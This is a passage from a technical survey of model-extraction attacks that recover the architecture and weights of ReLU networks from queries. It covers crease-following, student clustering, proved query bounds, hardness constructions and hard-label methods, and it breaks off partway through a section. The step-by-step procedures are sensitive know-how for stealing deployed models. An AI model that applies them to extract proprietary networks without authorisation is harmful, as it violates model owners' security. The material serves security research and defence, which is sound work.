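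They attacked a digit classifier with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 8 neurons. To keep the effective architecture close to the original, they used inputs from a large box, extending 1,000 units from the origin in each coordinate. On that box, the effective architecture is 784-8-7-8-7-6-7-8-6-1, with seven neurons in the second layer instead of eight. An attack that kept searching until it found eight correct groups in that layer would never finish, and one that accepted any eight groups would include a false one.

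Neurons that are always active contribute only a fixed linear map, so the attacker can't count them individually. In the example, take the inputs with x and y both between 1 and 3. Only u₃ switches there, which makes the effective architecture 2-1-0-1, and the network computes

2x + 2y + 3 − ReLU(0.5x + 2y − 5).

The attacker can recover u₃ from its crease, but the linear part, 2x + 2y + 3, could come from one always-active neuron or from ten, in one layer or in several. (One hard-label attack estimates the number of such neurons from the rank of a matrix.) If the copy only has to work on these inputs, the attacker can ignore this ambiguity and include the linear part directly.

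### Following boundaries to their bends

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed how to find a network's architecture from its neurons' boundaries. They proved that, under a condition discussed below, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. So when two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, the neurons are in the same layer. In the example, the lines of u₂ and u₃ cross at (3.6, 1.6) and both continue straight, while v₁'s boundary bends when it reaches u₃'s line.

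Their algorithm finds the first layer as follows:

1. Draw long random line segments far from the origin, where boundaries are less crowded, and locate the creases on each segment.
2. Around each crease, find more points of the same boundary with short segments, and fit a hyperplane to them by linear regression.
3. Check distant points on that hyperplane. If there is a crease at all of them, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron. Otherwise, save the original point for later layers.
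4. Count the distinct hyperplanes to get the layer's width, and read each neuron's weights and bias from its hyperplane's equation, up to sign and scale.

For the second layer, the attacker starts from a saved point and follows its boundary. From (0, 0) in the example, v₁'s boundary runs along x + y = 0 to u₃'s line and continues along x = −10/3. The slope of v₁ is always perpendicular to its boundary. Its scale is free, so the attacker can set it to (1, 1) before the bend. After the bend it is c(1, 0) for some unknown positive c. Only u₃ switches at the bend, so the change must be a multiple of u₃'s weights:

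c(1, 0) − (1, 1) = w(0.5, 2).

The solution is c = 0.75 and w = −0.5. At the other end of the stretch, the boundary meets u₂'s line at (1, −1) and continues along x − 3y = 4. The same calculation gives a weight of −2 for u₂. The true weights from u₂ and u₃ to v₁ are −4 and −1, twice the calculated values.

The attacker doesn't need u₃'s sign for this calculation. If u₃ were active on the other side, its slope would be reversed, but v₁ would also lose u₃'s contribution at the bend instead of gaining it. The two changes cancel, so w stays the same.

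The weights then determine the signs of the neurons in the earlier layer. At (0, 0), the contributions of the active first-layer neurons must add up to v₁'s slope of (1, 1). If u₂ had the opposite sign, it would be active there and contribute (2, −2), and if u₃ had the opposite sign, it would contribute (0.25, 1). The contribution of u₁ is a multiple of (1, 1), so the sum can be (1, 1) only if both u₂ and u₃ are inactive. In general, Rolnick and Körding avoid an exhaustive search by solving one linear system for all the signs in a layer.

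The attacker repeats this for each layer, using the points left over from the previous layer. When no points are left, only the output layer remains, so the procedure gives the depth as well as the widths.

### The theorem and its conditions

Rolnick and Körding prove that the algorithm recovers the architecture and all the weights, up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem has two main conditions and excludes a measure-zero set of networks, which randomly chosen weights would almost never produce.

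The first condition is that the output has a different linear formula on the two sides of every boundary. The example network violates it, because u₁'s boundary produces no crease at (−3, 2) or anywhere else between x ≈ −5.1 and x ≈ 0.9. If a check in step 3 landed in that gap, the attacker would mistake u₁ for a deeper neuron. Checks far from the origin would probably land outside such a small gap.

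The second condition is that the boundaries of any two connected neurons intersect. The example violates this too. When u₁ is inactive, v₁ equals −4u₂ − u₃ − 2, which is negative because u₂ and u₃ are at least zero. The boundary of v₁ therefore never reaches u₁'s line, and there is no bend from which to calculate the weight between the two neurons. Here the attacker can still get the weight from the slope at (0, 0), where u₁ is the only active first-layer neuron. In other networks, a missing intersection can mean that many different weights give the same outputs. The algorithm still recovers the weights between neurons whose boundaries do intersect.

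### Experiments and query counts

The theorem covers networks of any depth, but Rolnick and Körding's experiments used networks with only two to four layers. They recovered the first layer of these networks, and the second layer of the two-layer ones. Some networks were untrained and had 10 inputs. Others had been trained to label 1,000 random points or classify handwritten digits. The recovered weights were very accurate, but a small fraction of the second-layer weights was sometimes missing.

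The number of queries for the first layer grew linearly with its width. However, the algorithm stopped once it had found the desired number of neurons, so these runs used the known width. They don't show how many more queries an attacker would need to be confident that no neurons remained.

Rolnick and Körding expect the first layer to take on the order of

d₀ × (total number of hidden neurons) × log n₁

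queries, where d₀ is the number of inputs and n₁ the width of the first layer. About log n₁ lines should cross every first-layer boundary, each line meets a number of creases proportional to the total number of neurons, and fitting a hyperplane takes about d₀ queries. Deeper neurons therefore make the first layer more expensive, because the attacker has to examine their creases before ruling them out.

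For the later layers, they give no general bound. The query count could be proportional to the number of weights if the attacker reached each intersection directly, but it depends on how the boundaries are arranged and how the attacker explores them. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) therefore describes the method's query and time complexity as unknown. The paper's own algorithms also work without knowing the widths and have proved polynomial bounds, but they cover at most two hidden layers.

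In the one direct comparison, the attack of Carlini and colleagues needed 64 times fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's method on the same small network. However, the 2023 paper *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* describes Rolnick and Körding's method as more efficient in time. A likely reason is that the general attack of Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs.

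This method should need less memory than attacks that merge critical points, because the attacker can follow one neuron's boundary at a time. For a network with 784 inputs, a point and its hyperplane take about 12.5 kilobytes at 8 bytes per number, so one such pair for each of 256 neurons in the previous layer takes about 3.2 megabytes. This estimate is based on what the algorithm has to store and excludes the points saved for later layers.

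### Reading the architecture of convolutional layers

For a convolutional layer, the attacker must recover more than a width. Each neuron takes input from a small window of the image, and all neurons in one output channel apply the same grid of weights, the kernel, at different positions. The attacker needs the kernel size, the stride (the distance between neighboring windows), the number of channels, any zero padding around the image, and any pooling, which combines neighboring outputs into one.

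*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers architectural details from the weight vectors that existing attacks already compute at critical points. The attacker knows only the numbers of inputs and outputs.

A neuron with a 5-by-5 kernel on a single-channel image has at most 25 non-zero weights, all in one square. The square's size gives the kernel size, the smallest shift between squares gives the stride, and the number of distinct kernels gives the number of channels. Squares cut off at the image's edge indicate padding. A fully connected neuron has weights across the whole image, so weights confined to a smaller area show that the layer is convolutional.

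Pooling also has detectable effects. Max pooling passes on only the largest output in a small block, which creates extra creases where two outputs tie for largest. The weight vector at such a crease is the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel, and the largest shift gives the size of the block. Average pooling creates no extra creases, but it produces blocks of equal values in the next layer's vectors.

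Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested. They used 700 critical points per layer on one network, which had three convolutional layers with different kernel sizes, padding and pooling. On a smaller network with two convolutional layers, recovering all the parameters took 2^20.48 queries and about 159 seconds. Finding the architecture accounted for about 15% of those queries and 17 seconds, and parameter recovery needed the architecture queries anyway.

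Several of these rules need enough critical points. If the attacker finds no squares cut off at the edge, they infer that there is no padding, although the search may have missed such squares. If they find only every second window, the inferred stride is twice the true one. The networks tested were small enough that this caused no errors.

Rolnick and Körding's experiments recovered no layer beyond the second, and Daniely and Granot's proof goes no further than two hidden layers. These two works therefore don't settle the recovery of widths in deep networks. Liu, Ma and colleagues cite both in describing the recovery of widths in fully connected networks as "settled". They cite four works in all, including a 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*.

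### Training wide students and clustering their neurons

An attacker can also find the widths without searching for creases. In *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023), the attacker trains several student networks, each with more hidden neurons than the target, to reproduce the target's numerical outputs. The attacker then looks for neurons that recur in many of the students.

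The extra width makes training much more likely to succeed. In one test on a target with 16 inputs and 4 hidden neurons, only 2 of 1,024 students of the same size matched the target. With eight times as many hidden neurons, 72 of 128 students matched it, for the same total computation. These networks used a smooth activation, not ReLU.

A wide student that matches the target exactly must contain every target neuron at least once, up to sign and scale, unless the target has superfluous neurons. It may split a target neuron into two copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's. It may also contain neurons that cancel each other out or add only a constant or linear term. Neurons of this last kind usually differ from one student to the next, while copies of target neurons recur.

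The procedure has four steps:

1. Train students of increasing width for a short time to find a width at which the error gets close to zero.
2. Train N students of that width as accurately as possible.
3. Cluster the incoming weight vectors from all N students, discard small or poorly aligned clusters, and turn each remaining cluster into one neuron.
4. Train the reconstructed network further to correct small errors.

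For ReLU networks, the clustering compares only the directions of the vectors, since their lengths are arbitrary. It also treats opposite vectors as equal, because flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron's input changes the output only by a linear term. The attacker therefore fits a linear correction to the layer's output instead of recovering the signs.

If more than one hidden layer remains, the attacker freezes the recovered layer and trains a new set of students for the rest. The attacker infers the widths from the number of clusters, but must know the depth in advance because the students need the right number of layers from the start. The attacker must also know the activation function.

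Martinelli and colleagues tested two ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, using students four times as wide.

| Training data | Neurons recovered | Root-mean-square output error | Average angle to true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | about 72 | 0.0082 | about 1.7° |
| CIFAR-10 | about 123 | 0.0023 | about 4° |

(The neuron counts and angles are converted from the paper's size ratios and cosine distances.) The abstract gives an overhead of less than 10% in layer size, but the ReLU networks had overheads of 12% and 92%. The 92% was the largest overhead for any activation or dataset in the main results, and the error on the digit network was also the largest. The directions are much less precise than those from refined critical points, which have relative errors of around 2^−35.

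The reported tests on deeper fully connected networks used a smooth activation. On a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, the method recovered the first two widths exactly and found four extra neurons in the third. These results show that the approach can work beyond one hidden layer, but they do not show how well it works on deep ReLU networks.

### Few queries, long training

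Expand-and-Cluster needs few queries because every student learns from the same answers. For the digit classifiers, Martinelli and colleagues queried the target on its own training images. If they used the standard set of 60,000, they made about 1.2 queries per weight in the 64-neuron network, compared with 12 in the direct attack of Jagielski and colleagues. Each answer contained ten numbers, one per class.

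The images don't have to come from the target's training set, since clothing images worked about as well as digits for recovering a digit classifier. But ordinary images can't reveal every weight. The corner pixels have the same value in almost all digit images, so the students can't recover the weights attached to them, and Martinelli and colleagues left those pixels out of the clustering.

Training takes most of the computation. Each student trained to imitate a digit classifier could take up to 25,000 passes through the data on a graphics processor. At roughly six operations per weight for each image, 20 students with 256 hidden neurons each need up to 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. The paper gives no total running time for these networks, but it allowed 9 to 15 hours of training for a much smaller 8-4-2-1 network with 42 weights.

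The memory estimates below are for 20 students, each four times as wide as the target, with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and 8 bytes per number. The clustering compares every pair of the students' hidden neurons, so its distance matrix grows with the square of the width.

| Hidden neurons in the target | Weights of all students | Full distance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33 MB | 210 MB |
| 256 | 130 MB | 3.4 GB |
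| 4,096 | 2.1 GB | 859 GB |

Storing each distance only once would halve the figures in the last column. Training also needs working memory, but the attacker can reduce this by training the students one after another, which takes longer. The distance matrix is harder to avoid with this kind of clustering, and it would exceed the memory of most computers once the width reaches a few thousand.

### Imitation without recovering the weights

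An attacker who only wants similar predictions needs to train just one substitute network. The substitute can have any architecture, and its weights need not resemble the target's. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the substitute and the target give the same label.

Foerster and colleagues write that such attacks don't always need the architecture. They cite Oh and colleagues' finding that knowing it raises fidelity, but don't say by how much. Jagielski and colleagues showed in imitation tests that even complete knowledge of the training setup doesn't give an exact copy, partly because random choices during training lead the two networks to different weights.

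Martinelli and colleagues found that, on digit images, students with exactly the target's width usually imitated it poorly, and their weights didn't align with the target's. Tanh networks seemed to be the only exception. Knowing the target's width may still help, mainly because the attacker can then choose a larger one. These experiments measured errors in the numerical outputs, so they don't directly contradict the finding on fidelity.

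Training can also complete a partial extraction. *Extraction meets Distillation*, a 2026 paper, starts from weight directions recovered at critical points, estimates the biases and fits an output layer. It then trains the network further while protecting the recovered directions from change. Because some stages use privileged access to the target, the experiments are not end-to-end, and the paper describes them as "assisted extraction and reconstruction".

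## Proved bounds for shallow networks and worst-case hardness

Algorithms with proved polynomial bounds on both query count and running time exist for networks with one hidden layer and for many with two. A bound is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the quantities it depends on, such as the number of inputs and the width. Like the practical attacks, these algorithms measure changes of slope, but they come with proofs of which networks they cover and how close the copy will be.

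No theorem can promise exact recovery of every network, because a network with three neurons can differ from another in a place the attacker never tries. With one input x, the network

ReLU(x − c + w) − 2ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)

is zero except for a bump of height w between c − w and c + w. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) uses such bumps to prove that no finite set of queries can identify all ReLU networks. Whatever points the attacker has tried, a narrow enough bump fits between them. A theorem can either exclude such networks or accept the small error of overlooking a bump. Daniely and Granot exclude them, while Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, accept the error.

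### Exact recovery with one hidden layer

Daniely and Granot's first algorithm recovers a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of d₁ neurons:

1. Move along the first coordinate axis and find every crease by binary search.
2. At each crease, measure the network's linear formula on both sides. The difference gives the neuron's weights and bias, up to sign and scale.
3. Check whether the output bends upward or downward at the crease, which gives the sign of the neuron's outgoing weight.
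4. Subtract all the recovered neurons from the network. Only a linear formula remains, and d + 1 queries are enough to measure it.

The algorithm has no sign recovery step because a neuron with the wrong sign changes the output only by a linear term, which the last step corrects.

It can therefore copy Ramakrishnan's network, ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6, whose signs no attack can determine. One of the network's boundaries is parallel to the x axis, so this example uses the line (t, 2t) instead.

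| Crease | Formula before | Formula after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | −x − y − 8 | −y − 7 | x + 1 |
| (−1/2, −1) | −y − 7 | −6 | y + 1 |
| (2/3, 4/3) | −6 | x + y − 8 | x + y − 2 |

The output bends upward at all three creases, so the recovered neurons are ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(y + 1) and ReLU(x + y − 2). Subtracting them from the output leaves the linear term −x − y − 8. Two of the three neurons have the opposite sign inside the ReLU from the original, but adding the linear term makes the copy's output match the original's everywhere.

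The theorem requires the network to be in general position, which Daniely and Granot measure with a number between 0 and 1. They call this number δ, but we write ρ to avoid confusion with the share δ of inputs. In a ρ-regular network, the creases on each coordinate axis are at least ρ apart and between ρ and 1/ρ from the origin, and the network has a different linear formula on each piece of the axis. The boundaries also can't be nearly parallel to one another or to an axis.

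For every ρ-regular network, the algorithm makes O(d₁d + d₁ log(1/ρ)) queries. If one query takes time Q, the total time is O((d₁d + d₁ log(1/ρ))Q + d²d₁). The attacker must know that the network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and must have a suitable value for ρ. The attacker doesn't need to know the width in advance, because they can find it by counting the creases on the axis.

For a 784-128-1 network with ρ = 2^−20, the algorithm needs roughly 220,000 queries, or about 2.2 per weight, compared with 12 per weight in the direct attack of Jagielski and colleagues. The attacker has to store little more than the recovered weights, which take 0.8 megabytes. The query and memory figures are calculated from the algorithm, not measured. But the attacker would compute slopes from steps of 2^−42, which leaves only about 11 correct bits in 64-bit arithmetic for outputs near 1.

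All networks except a set of measure zero are ρ-regular for some ρ. Daniely and Granot also prove that adding a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to each weight makes any network regular with probability at least 1 − 2^−d. The resulting ρ may be exponentially small, but the query count stays polynomial because it depends on ρ only through its logarithm.

In the bump example, the slope is zero on both sides before the change, so a binary search misses the bump. After the change, the three neurons no longer cancel exactly. The output then slopes slightly on one side, which lets the search find the bump. But with 784 inputs, the slope may be around 2^−784. The proof assumes exact real numbers, whereas an oracle using 64-bit arithmetic couldn't store such a tiny change to a weight of ordinary size.

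### Exact recovery with two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot's second algorithm adds another hidden layer, of width d₂. It recovers the first layer and then treats the rest as a network with one hidden layer:

1. Find the creases along the first axis and compute the hyperplane through each. There are O(d₁d₂) of them.
2. Test which hyperplanes belong to first-layer neurons. For each hyperplane, pick points on it that lie across each of the others, and check for a crease there. Only first-layer boundaries pass every check.
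3. For each first-layer neuron, move in a direction that changes only that neuron's value. The side on which the output changes is the active side.
4. Use the recovered first layer to choose inputs that produce any desired non-negative values at the second layer, and apply the algorithm for one hidden layer there.

The theorem's time and query bounds are polynomial in d, d₁, d₂ and log(1/ρ). Besides regularity, the theorem assumes that the first layer is no wider than the input (d₁ ≤ d), so that the attacker can set the first-layer neurons' values independently, as the third and fourth steps require. It also assumes that changing any one first-layer output always changes the network's output, whatever non-negative values the first layer produces.

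Daniely and Granot show that the second condition holds for most weights if d₂ ≥ 3.5d₁. A wide second layer helps because its neurons are less likely to all be inactive at once. The 2-3-2-1 example network fails both conditions. Its first layer is wider than its input, and at (−3, 2) both second-layer neurons are inactive, so small changes in the first layer have no effect on the output.

The paper treats both widths as unknown, but the test in the second step uses d₁ + d₂ to choose how close to look for a crease. As written, the test therefore needs at least an upper bound on the total width. For a 784-100-350-1 network, that distance would be below 2^−1685, while the smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number is 2^−1074. The first step could also produce roughly 35,000 hyperplanes, which would take about 220 megabytes to store and up to 1.2 billion checks to sort out.

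The fourth step takes more queries than the algorithm for one hidden layer does on its own. Because the second layer receives only non-negative values, searching along a single axis may miss some boundaries. The attacker must therefore search along every axis, and can find the same neuron once on each. For a network with d inputs and d₁ neurons, the paper's theorem gives O(dd₁ log(1/ρ) + d₁d) queries for this case. In the proof, however, the algorithm recomputes each neuron up to d times, which makes the second term d₁d².

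Daniely and Granot describe their work as mostly theoretical and say that networks with one or two hidden layers are too shallow for practical use. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that queries can recover deeper networks, but with polynomial activations instead of ReLUs. Its bound is polynomial for a fixed number of layers L, but it includes a width raised to a power of about L², which is 9 for three layers.

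### Small average error for any network with one hidden layer

Chen, Klivans and Meka's theorem has no general position condition. It covers every network of the form

F(x) = s₁ReLU(w₁·x − b₁) + … + sₖReLU(wₖ·x − bₖ),

where each sᵢ is 1 or −1, each weight vector has length at most R, and each bias is at most B in size. With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm returns a network F′ whose mean squared error, the average of (F(x) − F′(x))², is at most ε on standard Gaussian inputs. These are inputs whose d coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/η).

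Instead of locating creases by binary search, which can miss a bump, the algorithm examines the whole of a long stretch:

1. Choose a random line and cut a long stretch of it into short intervals of equal length.
2. Measure the network's linear formula at the middle of each interval.
3. Subtract the formulas for every pair of intervals. Treat each difference as the weights and bias of a possible neuron, and discard any that are too large.
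4. Query the network at random Gaussian inputs, and use least squares to find the combination of possible neurons, plus a linear term, that best fits the answers.

If two neurons have clearly different boundaries, a random line very probably crosses them at well-separated points. The formulas on either side of a crossing then differ by exactly one neuron. If neurons have almost the same boundary, the line may cross all their boundaries within a single interval, and the attacker can't separate them. Chen, Klivans and Meka's main technical result is a proof that the attacker doesn't need to, because at most two neurons, or a linear formula alone, can closely approximate a whole cluster of such neurons.

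The bump also explains why the number of queries has to grow faster than log(1/ε). Near x = 0, missing a bump of height w adds about 0.27w³ to the mean squared error, so an attacker who accepts ε = 10⁻⁶ can ignore bumps less than about 0.03 wide. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 makes the narrowest bump that matters ten times narrower, and finding it takes about ten times as many queries. The limit R on the weights is necessary because large weights can make a very narrow bump tall enough to matter.

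The proof requires a very large number of queries. For a 784-128-1 network with weight vectors of length 1, a 10% chance of failure and a fairly generous separation of 0.01 between boundaries, the formulas give nearly 10^19 intervals if all their hidden constants are 1, and each interval takes hundreds of queries. Halving the root-mean-square error multiplies the number of intervals by about 23.

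Memory would be a problem too if the attacker kept every pair of intervals. But k neurons divide the line into at most k + 1 pieces, so almost all the differences are zero or repeats. With 128 neurons, removing the repeats leaves about 16,500 possible neurons, and the matrix for the least-squares step takes a little over 2 gigabytes. (Again, these figures follow from the algorithm and are not measurements.)

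The attacker must know that the network has one hidden layer and have bounds on k, R and B, because the step sizes depend on these bounds. The copy may have many more neurons than the original, so the attacker can't infer the original's width from it. The copy may also be inaccurate on inputs that are rare under a Gaussian distribution.

| | Daniely and Granot, one hidden layer | Daniely and Granot, two hidden layers | Chen, Klivans and Meka |
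|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | ρ-regular | ρ-regular, d₁ ≤ d, and the output always responds to each first-layer neuron | One hidden layer with bounded weights and biases |
| Known in advance | Depth and ρ | Depth, ρ and a bound on total width | Depth and bounds on k, R and B |
| Queries | O(d₁d + d₁ log(1/ρ)) | Polynomial in d, d₁, d₂ and log(1/ρ) | Polynomial in d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/η) |
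| Result | Same output on every input | Same output on every input | Mean squared error of at most ε on Gaussian inputs |

All three results depend on the attacker being able to choose inputs. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that learning from random inputs is much harder. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all networks with one hidden layer from such inputs if the answers contain even a little random noise.

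### Proved and heuristic polynomial time

The practical attacks on deep networks have no comparable theorems, even those described as polynomial. Their bounds give the work an attack takes if its steps succeed, and only rough arguments and experiments support the assumption that the steps will succeed.

Abad and colleagues credit the neuron wiggle with reducing the attack's running time to polynomial, but in the example network, no number of wiggle tests gives the right sign for u₃. The 2024 hard-label attack assumes that every neuron switches often enough, but Ito and colleagues found neurons in deep networks that don't.

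A neuron that switches in a fraction p of random trials takes about 1/p trials to find. If p halves with each layer, finding a neuron at layer 20 takes about a million trials. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a single ReLU with a known threshold, a weight vector of length 1, and possibly noisy answers. Up to logarithmic factors, its algorithm makes min(1/p, 1/ε) + d queries, where p is here the fraction of Gaussian inputs on which the neuron is active. The first term covers the search for an input that activates the neuron, and it never exceeds 1/ε because a neuron that is active rarely enough hardly affects the average error.

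An attack that makes polynomially many queries can still take more than polynomial time, as the 2020 attack does because it searches exhaustively for signs. Abad and colleagues describe the first hard-label attack as using polynomially many queries but exponential time.

A proved bound is a poor guide to speed in practice. On a 784-128-1 network, the heuristic attack of Carlini and colleagues took about 3 million queries, while the proved bound of Chen, Klivans and Meka is over 10^21. An attacker also can't always tell whether a theorem applies, because ρ depends on the unknown weights. Whether the algorithm is heuristic or proved, the attacker can test the copy on new inputs. If it agrees with the original on a million random inputs, with 95% confidence it is wrong on at most about three inputs in a million.

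### Networks that need exponentially many queries

Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks whose output is zero everywhere except inside one small box. To restrict one coordinate to the interval from a to b, they use three neurons:

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2ReLU(x − (a + b)/2).

This is a bump that reaches its maximum of (b − a)/2 in the middle of the interval. The network scales each bump to height 1, adds the bumps for k coordinates, and computes

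ReLU(T₁ + … + Tₖ − (k − 1)).

The sum can exceed k − 1 only if all k coordinates are inside their intervals. (The paper scales by 1/(b − a), but the factor should be 2/(b − a). With the paper's factor, the bumps have height 1/2 and the output is zero everywhere for k ≥ 2.) Without a ReLU on the output, the construction takes two hidden layers, with 3k neurons in the first and one in the second.

Dividing each of the k coordinates into p intervals gives p^k boxes. Each box has its own network, which outputs zero in every other box. A query in the wrong box therefore rules out only that box, and the attacker needs p^k queries in the worst case. With k = 8 and 256 intervals, the number of brightness levels in a pixel, extracting a network of 25 hidden neurons can take 2^64 queries. This bound holds however much computing power the attacker has.

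Unlike the single bump, these boxes can persist when the weights change slightly. On most of the unit cube, the last neuron's value before the ReLU is far below zero, so a tiny change doesn't affect the output there. Daniely and Granot's theorem excludes these networks because their output is insensitive to the first layer almost everywhere.

But these networks are hard to copy only if the copy must be exact. A copy that always returns zero is correct on all but one of the p^k boxes. The owner of an ordinary network could add such a box to make exact extraction infeasible, but an attacker could ignore the box and still copy everything of practical value.

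### Deciding whether two networks are equivalent

Even someone who has both sets of weights may be unable to tell whether a copy gives the same output as the original on every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard when each input coordinate is 0 or 1, so it probably has no efficient general solution.

Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers v₁, …, v_d add up to a target T. An input x of zeros and ones selects some of the numbers, and v·x is their sum. For whole numbers, the network is

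ReLU(v·x − T + 1/2) + ReLU(v·x − T − 1/2) − 2ReLU(v·x − T).

The network returns 1/2 if the selected numbers add up to the target T and 0 otherwise. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12, it returns 1/2 for the input (1, 0, 1), which selects 3 and 9. With the target 13, it returns 0 for all eight inputs. Deciding whether this network is equivalent to one that always returns zero requires solving the subset sum problem.

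The restriction to zeros and ones matters here because the problem is easier over all real inputs when the networks have one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can then decide equivalence. The algorithm subtracts one network from the other, checks whether all the creases cancel, and then tests the remaining linear formula at d + 1 points. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete. A single input can prove two networks different, but no efficient general method is known for proving them the same.

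Allowing a small error doesn't make the problem easier in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two networks' outputs always differ by less than ε is also coNP-complete. However, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for networks with typical weights and suitably narrow layers.

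These results limit only what an attacker can verify, so an attack may return a perfect copy even if nobody can efficiently confirm that it is perfect.

### Networks that contain a secret key

A copy that always returns zero approximates the box networks well, so they don't rule out efficient approximate extraction. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) constructs deeper networks for which even a rough copy is hard to obtain.

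The hardness proofs start from a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into a single bit. The function is quick to compute with the key, but without it no one can efficiently predict the output on a new input much better than by guessing, even after querying the function on many other inputs. If a network computes such a function, its weights contain the key, and an efficient extraction attack would break the function.

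The network also has to accept real numbers, and an input such as 0.01 might reveal more than a bit would. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prevent this with a construction by Daniely and Vardi. The first layer rounds each coordinate to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it is positive. A ReLU network is continuous, so the rounding must be gradual in a narrow band around zero. The network therefore subtracts a penalty P(z), which is at least 1 whenever a coordinate is in that band, and computes

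ReLU(g(rounded z) − P(z)),

where g is the pseudorandom function. The penalty makes the output zero wherever the rounding is incomplete. Anyone who can query g on bits could therefore compute every answer the network gives, so real inputs reveal nothing extra.

The rounding and the final ReLU add two hidden layers. By the theorem, if polynomial-size networks with L hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions, then no efficient algorithm can use queries to learn every network with L + 2 hidden layers to a mean squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of about 1/4, so the theorem rules out fairly crude copies as well as exact ones.

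The result requires these pseudorandom functions to exist, and Chen, Gollakota and colleagues give two assumptions under which they would. The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption is that certain products of secret exponents are hard to distinguish from random values. It gives functions with L = 4, so the hardness result applies at six hidden layers. The Learning with Errors assumption is that linear equations are hard to solve once small errors are added. It gives a hardness result at a fixed depth that the paper doesn't specify.

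This leaves open whether arbitrary networks with two to five hidden layers can be learned efficiently from queries. Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm works for one hidden layer, and the hardness result is for six. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues also prove hardness for two hidden layers, but only for learning from random inputs. Settling the question for queries seems to depend on a long-standing open question about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

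The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, in work including Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). This affects none of these query bounds, NP-hardness results or cryptographic assumptions. It removes the support for some more specific time bounds, such as the claim in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting regions takes exponential time in the number of inputs.

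### Why attacks on trained networks can still succeed

A hardness theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that works on every network in a class. An attack can still succeed on the networks people train, even if it fails on specially constructed ones. Jagielski and colleagues prove hardness results and demonstrate a successful direct attack on trained networks in the same paper. They write that any efficient attack must make assumptions that exclude the hard cases.

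Ordinary training probably won't produce those cases. A box that contains none of the training examples doesn't affect the training error, so gradient descent is unlikely to create one. Gradient descent also couldn't learn a pseudorandom function from examples, since by definition no efficient method can, so someone would have to write the key into the weights deliberately. This doesn't prove that every trained network is easy to extract.

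Trained networks can also be hard to extract for reasons the cryptographic theorem doesn't explain, such as neurons that rarely switch or deep, narrow layers that give too few equations. These difficulties come from how particular attacks gather evidence, so a better attack might avoid them. But no attack can efficiently extract all of Chen, Gollakota and colleagues' networks unless the underlying cryptographic assumptions are false.

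## When the oracle returns only a class label

With a hard-label oracle, the attacker can detect creases only along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. This surface is flat within each linear region and usually bends where it crosses a neuron's activation boundary. The main hard-label attacks recover the weights from these bends.

Suppose the oracle for the 2-3-2-1 example network returns only whether the output is positive. The decision boundary is then a single line that follows x + 4y = 12.4 on the far left and bends six times.

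| Bend | Neuron that switches | Decision boundary after the bend |
|---|---|---|
| (−5.47, 4.47) | u₁ | x − 14y = −68 |
| (−3.33, 4.62) | v₁ | 2x − 7y = −39 |
| (10.6, 8.6) | u₂ | 6x − y = 55 |
| (9.63, 2.77) | v₁ | 7x + 6y = 84 |
| (12.55, −0.64) | u₃ | x − 7y = 17 |
| (1.25, −2.25) | u₁ | x − y = 3.5 |

The neuron v₂ doesn't bend the decision boundary. The output is zero only where v₂ = v₁ + 3, so v₂ is at least 3 everywhere on the boundary and never switches there. In their 2024 paper, Carlini and colleagues concede that their attack can't find the weights of a neuron that doesn't help shape the decision boundary.

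Labels also don't reveal the output's scale, since doubling the output doesn't change any label. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore accept a copy whose output is a fixed positive multiple of the original's.

### Measuring a slope with one-bit answers

The attacker finds a point on the decision boundary by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the interval between them. The attacker then finds the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point. With two classes, the normal lies along the gradient of the network's output. With more classes, it lies along the gradient of the difference between the two largest outputs.

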